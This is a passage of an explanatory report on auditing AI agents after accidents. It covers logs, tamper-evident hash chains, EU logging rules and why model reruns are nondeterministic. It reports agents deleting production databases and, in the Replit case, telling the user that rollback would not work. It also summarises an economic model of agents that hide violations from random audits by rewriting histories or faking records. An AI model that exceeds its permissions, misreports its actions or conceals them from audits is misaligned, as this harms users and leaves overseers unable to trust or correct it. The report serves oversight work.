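# Auditing AI systems after the fact, and the problem of rationalised decisions

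## What an audit after an accident has to establish

An audit is an evidence-based examination of an organisation, process or system, normally by people independent of those who run it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes it as a systematic evaluation, typically of compliance with existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. According to *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025), the fields that rely on audits use them both to explain what is happening within a system and to verify that it meets requirements. People want both after an accident. A company whose software has destroyed its customer records, for example, wants to know what the software did and whether somebody broke a rule.

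A pre-deployment audit tests an AI system against stated criteria before it goes into use. A real-time check runs alongside the system and can stop or flag an action before or as it takes effect. A post-hoc audit begins after a decision or accident. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write that most evaluation in machine learning still takes place before deployment, although many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only later, when the data shift and people use the systems in unplanned ways. Post-hoc audits can catch those behaviours, but Verma and colleagues warn that harm may spread while repairs to a system already in use wait for an audit.

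Many recent accidents involve generative models, programs that produce new text, images or code after training on large collections of examples. A language model builds its text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one, often by a weighted random draw called sampling. An agent is a generative model that acts through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* distinguishes agents from ordinary chatbots by their ability to search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. Conventional code called scaffolding passes the model's commands to these tools and returns the results.

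A log records a system's inputs, outputs, settings and actions as it runs. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) recommends activity logs partly because investigators can use them to tie an agent's behaviour to specific choices by its user. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) want developers to keep a log for every component, including filters and scaffolding, so that an investigator can see which component contributed to an accident. The transcript is the part of the log that contains the prompts, text, tool calls and tool results from one run of a model. It often includes a chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before it answers or acts. A stated reason is any reason that the model, an explanation tool or the organisation gives for a decision, and it may be given long after the run.

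### The deleted customer table

The following case is invented. A retailer gives an agent the job of maintaining its database. The database holds a live customer table, "customers_v2", and an older table, "customers", left over from a migration two years before. One night the agent deletes customers_v2. The next morning an engineer asks the agent why, and it replies that it took the table for a duplicate of the older one. The company holds:

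- the prompt, an instruction to free storage space by removing tables that nobody needs;
- the tool call, a single timestamped command that deletes customers_v2, with the database's confirmation;
- the chain of thought from before the command, which lists the tables by size, notes that customers_v2 and customers have the same columns, and ends with the remark that deleting customers_v2 would free the most space;
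- the later explanation, which is the only place where the word "duplicate" occurs.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's production database (the live one, on which a business depends). The agent later wrote to the user, Jason Lemkin, that it had "panicked" (SFist, 2025). In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself and got what he called a "written confession", according to The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*.

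In each case, an explanation was available on request, but an investigator still has to establish what happened, what caused it, whether it was justified and whether it will recur. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be useless for another.

### What happened

The log is the most direct evidence here. The retailer's investigator can establish from the tool call which command the agent issued, when, and against which table. To establish that customers_v2 was live, the investigator also needs the database's records of which programs were reading and writing the table that night. This is why Ezell and colleagues ask developers to retain details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it.

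An agent's own account of an accident is a poor substitute for an audit. After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database, it told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the database, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the agent without checking, he might have given up on recovering the data.

Press accounts of the PocketOS deletion disagree about what the agent was told to do. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". But the agent's reply, printed in the same article, includes the statement that Crane never asked it to delete anything, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* also describes a deletion without explicit instructions. The missing transcript, with the full prompt, would show whether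 anyone gave a clean-up command.

### What caused it

For an investigator, a cause is something that actually produced the decision. If it alone had been different, the decision would have changed or become less likely. A decision can have several causes. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent accidents into three groups, borrowing from aviation accident investigation, where analysts trace a chain from an organisation's practices down to an individual's error. System factors are training and design choices that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data or the scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to a particular job, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with excessive permissions or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are closest to the accident. They are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or execution that are visible in the agent's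 behaviour.

The last group alone gives four possible explanations for the deleted table. The agent may never have looked up when customers_v2 last changed (observation). It may have taken identical columns as a sign of identical contents (understanding). It may have recognised that the table was in use and selected it anyway because it was the largest (decision-making). Or it may have planned to delete the old table and issued the command with the wrong name (execution). The chain of thought is evidence against a wrong name, since customers_v2 appears there before it appears in the command. It does not rule out the other three explanations, and a chain of thought is not always faithful, meaning that it does not always include what influenced the decision.

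Establishing causes therefore takes more kinds of evidence than establishing events. Ezell and colleagues match user prompts and outside information to contextual factors, and change logs and scaffolding records to system factors. Reasoning traces and outputs can be relevant to all three groups. The researchers illustrate the lack of such material with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The sequence of events is public, but they could not tell from public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway.

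Conventional software usually lets an investigator go further. If the retailer had used a script with a rule that deletes the larger of any two tables with matching columns, an engineer could restore a copy of the database, rerun the script, watch it delete customers_v2 and find the line responsible. Some faults in ordinary programs, such as those that depend on exact timing, are hard to reproduce, but a line of code is still responsible. With the agent, the engineer can trace the deletion command back through the scaffolding to the model's output, but can then establish only that the model, given its input, assigned the command's tokens enough probability for the software to pick them. No line of code contains the rule "delete customers_v2"; the probabilities come from an enormous number of numerical parameters that training adjusted together. A rerun may also produce a different command,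 because sampling and several less visible sources of variation can change the output.

Full access to the model does not remove this difficulty. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its model GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had the model, the training data and the list of changes, but as Ezell and colleagues note, it could only hypothesise that changes that had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination. OpenAI could study many examples of this tendency across conversations, while an investigator looking into a single deletion has much less evidence.

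Some causes lie outside the model, and these are often the easiest to prove. Techzine lists several in the PocketOS case. The agent used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions, the hosting provider Railway required no confirmation before deleting a storage volume, and the backups were on the volume that the agent deleted. An engineer can verify each by inspecting the configuration. The agent's reply focused on its own failures to check, and an audit that went no further would have left the token's permissions and the backups' location unchanged.

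### Whether it was justified

A justification is what would make a decision right, but it may have played no part in causing the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour, but the government may introduce it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Reducing obesity would still justify the tax, even though it was not the government's reason for acting, or not its only one.

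Othello's murder of Desdemona is the encyclopedia's example of an explanation without a justification. He kills her because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His belief explains the killing, but nothing justifies it. Likewise, if the retailer's agent did delete the table because it had been wrongly classified as a duplicate, the agent's reply would accurately report the cause without justifying the deletion.

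An investigator needs a standard as well as facts to judge the deletion. The investigator must decide whether the prompt authorised the agent to delete tables without asking, whether company policy required a backup first, and whether the verdict should depend on what was true of the table or on what the agent could have found out. Logs cannot establish which standard applies. The choice of standard was also at issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that United States courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates. The tool's developer replied that it met a different criterion of fairness, calibration across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that two analyses of the same data can reach opposite conclusions when nobody has fixed the criterion beforehand.

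A rationalisation is a justification presented as the cause of an act. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) defines it as the reverse of rational action: instead of working out what to do from beliefs and desires, a person acts first and then concocts the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. For example, someone shoots a man and concludes from having done so that the man was a threat. The person need not be lying. Cushman describes an experiment whose participants were tricked into believing that they had chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece, and then came to like the supposed choice more. He argues that rationalising is useful to people because instincts and customs often embody good sense that conscious reasoning can learn from. However, the benefit is to later reasoning. On his account the beliefs are constructed after the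 act, so they don't directly help an investigator find what caused it.

Cushman writes about rationalisation in humans, and the term applies to models in a more limited sense. Calling the agent's explanation in the retailer's case a post-hoc rationalisation means that it makes the deletion look sensible but that something else caused the deletion. The agent need not have been embarrassed or meant to deceive. An auditor cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is a rationalisation. "I took it for a duplicate" fits the note about matching columns, but a person or model could easily have come up with it afterwards by looking at two tables with nearly the same name. Even if customers_v2 had been a duplicate, that would not show that the agent deleted it for that reason.

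The PocketOS reply made the deletion look reckless, so it was hardly a rationalisation, but it was still a stated reason and needs the same scrutiny. Business Today remarked that the agent "did not hallucinate" and had given a detailed analysis. A reader with the system prompt can check some of that analysis, such as whether the rules the agent listed were there. The agent's statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment is a claim about what preceded the act, and self-reproach does not make it more reliable.

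### Whether it will recur

Aviation keeps this question apart from blame. The sole objective of an accident investigation under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, is to help prevent further accidents, as Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains. Any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate, according to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Rules for AI are moving towards a similar separation within a single document. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the chain of events, the root cause analysis and the provider's response as separate items in a report.

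To estimate the chance of another deletion, the retailer needs evidence from beyond that night about how often the agent issues such commands in similar conditions, which permissions it still has, and what has changed since. It also needs to know the cause in some detail. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle and similar harms, one set off by unexpected braking and the other by a misidentified stop sign. If a database records both only as "collision", engineers can't tell from it that the two accidents need separate repairs.

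Some repairs work even if the cause is never settled. Fortune reported that after the Lemkin deletion, Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code. None of these depends on whether the agent "panicked". The retailer could likewise prevent a repeat of the customers_v2 deletion by withdrawing the agent's permission to delete tables. If the agent confused similar tables, clearer names and a comparison of their contents would remove much of the remaining risk. If it picked the table because it was the largest thing it could remove, those measures would do little, and the agent might delete the backups the next time it was told to free space.

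## What logs record, what they miss, and how they are protected

The retailer has enough evidence to establish that the agent deleted customers_v2. An investigator needs a much fuller record to explain the deletion, judge it or estimate the chance of another. Most of that record will exist only if somebody set up the system beforehand to save it.

### The items an investigator needs

The model version matters because a developer can update a model without changing its product name. A retailer that knows only the product name may test a newer model the next morning, see no deletion and wrongly conclude that the old model's behaviour was a fluke. Without the version, it can't estimate whether the deletion will recur. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep a change log for each new version, covering training data, learning methods and scaffolding, so that an investigator can check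 whether a recent update introduced the fault.

The system prompt is text written by the developer, which the scaffolding adds to every conversation by default. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Nothing in the users' messages would have explained those replies. The retailer's agent may have had a system prompt that told it to confirm every deletion with an engineer, in which case the deletion broke a rule. Or the prompt may have told it to finish jobs without interrupting anybody, in which case the deletion arguably followed instructions. An investigator who doesn't have the system prompt can't decide whether the deletion was justified.

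The rest of the context is everything else the model received, including retrieved documents and web pages. Suppose the agent had opened a two-year-old migration note that described customers_v2 as a temporary copy. The note would be a likely cause of the deletion, and an investigator who never saw it would probably blame the model. Logging only the note's file name is a weak substitute for logging its text, because somebody may have edited the file since. The log should also contain the text as it reached the model, because scaffolding can cut parts of it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it doesn't receive all the error messages.

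Sampling settings matter mainly for a rerun. They include the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a less probable token, and the seed, a number that starts the sequence of random draws. If the agent ran at a high temperature and an engineer reruns it at a low one, the change in temperature alone could produce a different command, so the engineer would learn little about whether the deletion was a rare draw or the usual result.

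Tool calls and their results show what happened. From the call alone, the retailer could not tell whether a deletion had succeeded or failed. The results also help explain the cause. The agent picked customers_v2 after listing the tables by size. If that listing included the date each table was last changed, the agent overlooked it. If the date was missing, the agent never saw it, and adding it to the listing might prevent a similar accident.

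The command succeeded because the agent's database login allowed deletions. A record of permissions, and of how the agent got them, would show whether an engineer granted that right deliberately or the agent found an administrator's password in a file. The retailer needs to know which happened because the fixes differ. A record of human approvals would also help establish who was responsible. If an engineer clicked a confirmation box, the engineer may share responsibility for the deletion, depending on what the box displayed.

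Timestamps put these events in order. If the database warned that customers_v2 was in use, the investigator has to know whether the agent received the warning before or after sending the command. The two machines' clocks may differ by several seconds, which is enough to reverse the apparent order, so the log should also number its entries in sequence.

### The incident-analysis scheme

Ezell and colleagues sort this material into activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information. Much of it is private or commercially sensitive, so they separate what a company should put in every incident report from what it should keep and hand to an investigator on request.

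| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts without sensitive data | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps and identifiers |
| System documentation and access | Public documentation, the exact version, and settings such as temperature and seed | Training and design documents, test results and change logs; in severe cases, scaffolding code and access to the model |
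| Tool information | The tool's version, functions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, what came back, any errors, and how the agent gained access |

A reconstruction, in which investigators run the incident again under the original conditions, requires the most information and access. They need the model's complete inputs, the same model version and the same runtime environment. They may also need to examine the model's internal workings, and Ezell and colleagues suggest doing so under supervision on the developer's premises. The retailer can't supply all of this. It has the database and perhaps the prompts, but if it rents the agent from one company and that company rents the model from another, those companies hold the scaffolding logs and the model.

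Even a complete activity log omits some relevant information. When an agent works through a web browser, its log consists of page snapshots, which may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to keep some facts about tools separately and to ask users for others, such as which software libraries they had installed.

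Outsiders usually have far less than this. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor take their cases from news articles. According to Ezell and colleagues, their entries lack the key items in all three groups. The AI Incident Database attributed one chatbot's offensive remarks about minority groups to "distributional bias". Readers can't tell from that label whether, for example, the instructions given to human raters had skewed the training.

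### Records of decisions by people

An activity log begins when the agent starts work, but the decision that led to an accident may have been made months earlier. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose an audit trail that covers the whole life of a system. It is a chronological, tamper-evident ledger that links technical changes to the people who authorised them. The ledger holds approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside model versions and test results, so an auditor can search them together.

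Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for logs with an imagined bank whose chatbot answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer complains that the chatbot steered them to a product the bank's own underwriters consider unsuitable. The bank has to find out which version of the model was answering customers at the time, which prompt templates and settings it used, who had approved it, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. The researchers write that in many organisations these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, so nobody can easily assemble a timeline.

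The proposed trail would have entries from every stage. When selecting a model, a company would record the release identifier, the intended and excluded uses, and the person or team responsible. When adapting the model, it would number each version of its prompts, tool definitions and safety policies, and record who changed them and when. Before release, it would record what the tests covered and which limitations it knew about. In the retailer's case, such entries might show that a manager gave the agent permission in March to delete tables and waived a trial on a copy of the database, neither of which would appear in the transcript from the night of the deletion.

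Ojewale and colleagues have also released a software library that adds this kind of logging to common development tools, and they report that it takes little effort to install. Their scenarios are illustrations, so they don't show how much faster or more accurate a real investigation would become. Approval entries also depend on people recording their real reasons. If the manager recorded "low risk" as the reason for the waiver but was really trying to meet a deadline, the trail contains the wrong reason.

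### How a tamper-evident log works

After an accident, the people who hold the log may have a motive to change it. Changes are commonly made detectable by linking the entries with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. If the hash function is sound, nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same hash.

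Let e_i be the entry numbered i, let h_i be the hash stored with it, and let H be the hash function. The rule is:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) joined to e_i)

The retailer's log might work as follows:

1. The software starts from an agreed value, h_0.
2. It writes the prompt as e_1, joins it to h_0 and hashes the result to get h_1.
3. It writes the list of tables as e_2, joins it to h_1 and hashes the result to get h_2.
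4. It writes the command that deletes customers_v2 as e_3 and computes h_3 from h_2 and e_3.
5. It writes the database's confirmation as e_4 and computes h_4 from h_3 and e_4.
6. It sends h_4 to an outside party, such as an auditor, who stores it with the date.

Suppose an employee later edits e_3 so that the command names the old table, "customers". An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a new value for h_3. Since h_4 depends on h_3, it changes too and doesn't match the h_4 in outside storage. The same check exposes removed or inserted entries.

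The outside copy is essential because an employee with control of the whole log could edit e_3, recompute h_3 and h_4, and leave a consistent chain. The employee could also delete e_4, since the first three entries form a valid chain by themselves. Entries can therefore be rewritten undetected until the next hash is sent out, so a company that sends one each night leaves up to a day's entries exposed. The method can detect tampering, but it can't prevent it or restore the original text.

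A matching chain proves that the entries haven't changed since the outside party received the hash, but not that they were true or complete when the software wrote them. If a bug makes the scaffolding record "customers" when it sends "customers_v2" to the database, the chain will preserve the false entry. If the agent can run commands through a route that the logging software doesn't cover, the log will omit them. An investigator can find some of these errors and omissions by comparing the agent's log with one from a separate system that the agent can't write to, such as the database's own record of the commands it carried out.

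### When an agent can hide what it did

Inspecting an AI agent more often can give it more reason to conceal what it does. The economists Gans and Holden (2026) analyse this problem with a mathematical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and if it chooses the latter, it also chooses how much to conceal. It might rewrite a command history or route a step through a part of the system with weaker logging. It might also present a record of actions it did not take, as some agents learned to do in a real incident in July 2026. The company that provides the agent audits it at random and can add a penalty for detected violations to the agent's training objective.

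The starting point is a standard result from the economics of crime: a violation doesn't pay if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Let g be the gain, S the penalty and p the probability of an audit. If an audit always finds the violation, deterrence requires pS to be at least g, so a large penalty allows audits to be rare. Concealment changes the sum. Suppose that a method of concealment, c, costs the agent k(c) and leaves an audit with a probability d(c) of finding the violation. The violation then fails to pay only if p × d(c) × S is at least g − k(c). Deterrence has to hold for whichever method suits the agent best, so the audit probability must satisfy:

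p ≥ (1/S) × the largest value of (g − k(c)) / d(c)

With a hypothetical gain of 10 and penalty of 160, auditing 6.25% of runs is enough to deter an agent that can't hide anything. If the agent can halve the chance of detection at a cost of 2, its gain falls to 8, but the company must audit 10% of runs because each audit is half as likely to catch it (8 / 0.5 = 16, which is 10% of 160). If the agent can erase the evidence completely at a cost of 6, it keeps a gain of 4 with no risk of being caught, so no audit rate or penalty will deter it.

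In the model, stronger auditing therefore deters some violations but leads agents that still violate to conceal more. Gans and Holden show that the chance of catching such an agent can fall as a result. For example, if the company doubles its audits from 10% to 20% of runs, but better concealment cuts the success rate of each audit from 80% to 30%, the chance of detection drops from 8% to 6%. A company that finds fewer violations after tightening its audits can't tell from that number alone whether conduct has improved.

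In Gans and Holden's model, rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. If the agent can easily erase the evidence, they recommend making concealment harder or reducing the gain from violations, for instance by giving the agent credit for stopping when it has no authorised way to finish. A hash-chained log with outside copies would make concealment harder because changes to old entries would be much easier to detect, but it would do little about steps that the agent keeps out of the log.

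These effects are theoretical, and nobody has measured them in deployed agents. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it assumes an agent that correctly understands the odds of an audit and weighs them against the gain. A trained model may not behave that way. Gans and Holden also note that a stated penalty need not change which action an agent prefers, and that concealment may use none of the agent's own resources if it runs on the provider's computers.

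### What European law requires, and from when

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For remote biometric identification, the logs must at least record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the article with the latest changes.

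For other systems, Article 12 doesn't list what a log must contain. It doesn't mention system prompts or sampling settings, and it doesn't require tamper evidence. A company could plausibly comply with records that are too sparse to reconstruct a decision.

Under the European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024), providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 puts a matching duty on deployers for the logs they control, so neither company has to obtain logs that only the other holds.

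None of these duties applies yet. The general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

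Some systems will remain outside the rules even then. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission can also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for certain products if other product law already gives equivalent protection. The retailer's database agent would probably not count as high-risk, so contracts and company policy would mostly determine how long its logs are kept.

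### Short retention and privacy

Retention periods under those policies can be much shorter than six months. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. For approved customers, Anthropic and OpenAI also offered agreements to store no data by default. The retailer noticed its missing table the next morning and could ask for the logs in time. The imagined bank received its complaint after several months, when logs kept for 30 days would be gone and even those kept for the Act's six-month minimum might be.

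Storing logs for longer increases the privacy risk to the people whose data they contain. An agent that maintains a customer database may read names, addresses and orders, and each copy of its transcript is another place from which they can leak. European data protection law still applies to such data, and Article 19 allows it to override the six-month minimum. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a limited initial period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They would also allow longer storage from the start where accidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account.

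Redaction protects privacy but can remove evidence of an incident's cause along with the personal details. If hidden instructions in a customer's email misled an agent, the email is the most important evidence, and a report that blanks it out will make the agent's behaviour look inexplicable. This is one reason Ezell and colleagues accept redaction in the incident report but want investigators to have access to the complete logs.

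Deleting a customer's details from an old entry breaks a hash chain in the same way as tampering does. A standard solution is to store the text of each entry separately and put only a hash of that text, computed with a secret random number, into the chain. The company can then delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain. The random number stops anyone from recovering a name by hashing likely guesses. An auditor could still see that the entry existed and when the software wrote it, but not what the agent had been told.

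## Why rerunning a model may not reproduce its decision

An unaltered model can respond differently to the same visible input, a property known as nondeterminism. Suppose the retailer kept a complete log of the night its agent deleted customers_v2. An engineer restores a copy of the database and gives the agent the same input, but this time it deletes the old table, "customers". The mismatch does not by itself show that somebody falsified the log or that the provider changed the model.

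### Random draws

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The software around the model turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all tokens j)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out. Suppose the agent has begun a deletion command and only three table names could come next, each a single token:

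| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| customers_v2 | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| customers | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| old_orders | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the agent would name a table other than customers_v2 about one time in three, even if nothing in the system had failed or changed. A single rerun that leaves the table intact is therefore weak evidence, and an investigator would need many reruns to estimate how often the agent deletes it.

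The seed makes these draws repeatable in principle. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that most serving programs use. The program draws a random number for each possible next token, multiplies it by the temperature, adds the result to the token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The same seed gives the same random numbers, so the same scores lead to the same token. At a temperature of 0, the random part disappears, so the program always picks the token with the highest score.

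Engineers can't always use these controls. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some of the newest hosted models may not accept a temperature setting. A logged setting can also be wrong. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) reports that the experiment's logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the requests had omitted it and the models had run at the provider's default.

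### Rounding and server load

Even with the right seed and temperature, the scores themselves can vary. Computers store most non-whole numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The rounding makes the order of addition matter. Take a machine that keeps three digits, and let a = 1,230, b = 4 and c = 4:

- (a + b) + c: 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,234 again, so the answer is 1,230.
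- a + (b + c): 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

Real computers work in binary, but they have the same problem. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

A model computes each score through a huge number of additions, divided among the parallel cores of a graphics processor (GPU). The cores may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that the calculations language models use to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first, so this order is not why their results vary, though many engineers blame it. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got exactly the same result every time.

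The main cause is variation in how busy the server is. A provider processes several users' requests together in a batch to make better use of the GPU, and the batch size depends on how many requests are arriving. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up sums differently depending on the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and combines the halves as (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, the other requests keep the processors busy, so one processor adds all four numbers in sequence. The other requests therefore change the order of the addition, which can change the last digits of the result, even though their data never enter the sum.

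Such small differences matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If customers_v2 scores 2.000 and customers scores 1.999, a rounding difference of 0.002 can swap them. With the scores in the table above, rounding would change nothing at a temperature of 0. But an agent may write thousands of tokens before it acts, and a near tie at any of them can change the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server, with 512 tokens of output each. The two versions commonly agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed throughout. After the first difference, most diverged again almost immediately.

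Thinking Machines measured the overall effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers asked it 1,000 times, at a temperature of 0, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the researchers repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

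Without those kernels, the most common text appeared only 78 times, so two random completions would have matched less than 8% of the time. An investigator who treated any mismatch as a sign of tampering would therefore accuse many honest providers. Both birthplaces are correct, however, and the wording can change without changing the decision.

Khatchadourian's experiments compared the decisions agents made when they repeatedly sorted the same invented compliance alerts into those to escalate, dismiss or investigate. Google's Gemini Flash, with a requested temperature of zero, made the same decision in all three trials for 68% of 50 cases. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, running locally with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed, made the same decision in all eight trials for 86%. These figures do not isolate the effect of rounding. The software also recorded a default decision whenever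 it could not read one in the agent's answer, so some apparent changes may come from badly formatted answers.

### What identical outputs cost

The simplest remedy is to handle one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a local model run this way with a fixed seed produces identical output each time, but a busy provider would lose far too much capacity. Batch-invariant kernels allow requests to be batched but can't use some of the fastest methods of addition. In a separate speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, Thinking Machines generated 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the default, though the researchers had put little effort into optimising it.

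Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea. Gond and colleagues object that these modes slow down everybody in a batch. In their test, a server with eleven ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode cut the total to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, works as follows:

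1. It generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary way, at whatever batch size the server happens to have.
2. It runs the model over those tokens again in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If the second pass gives the same tokens, it releases them to the user.
4. If a token differs, it keeps the tokens before the mismatch, takes the second pass's token at that point, discards the rest and continues from there.

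LLM-42 runs the check only on requests that need repeatable answers. When one request in eleven needed them, it produced 911 tokens per second, almost as many as the ordinary mode.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, avoids the second pass by fixing the batch size in advance. It processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of constant size, such as 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. It handled 15–324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. However, the dummy entries are wasteful when the server has few requests. With a single active request, CoRun became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the fixed size exceeded 64.

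When every request needed a repeatable answer, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one workload, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's. The results may differ at least partly because the two teams compared LLM-42 with different programs.

LLM-42's selective approach seems suited to audits, since investigators examine only a small share of requests, but the provider must choose which requests to make deterministic before anyone knows which will end in an accident. If the retailer's agent ran in ordinary mode on the night of the deletion, a deterministic rerun will give the same text every time, but not necessarily the text from that night. The provider would have had to turn determinism on beforehand, perhaps for every agent with permission to delete data.

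Even a "deterministic" mode may not guarantee identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into chunks or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request. They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang under such variations and compared the scores bit by bit. With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, both programs produced mismatches in every category of test. Many of these mismatches would not change the chosen token, but an investigator can't assume an exact match just because the mode was on. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models and comes with a formal proof, but it runs more slowly than either program's default mode.

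A change of hardware or software can also prevent exact reproduction. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, kernel version and number format from CoRun's guarantee, and Thinking Machines warns that a different GPU or software version can give different values. If an investigation starts a year after an accident, the provider may already have replaced both the GPUs and the software.

### Changed surroundings

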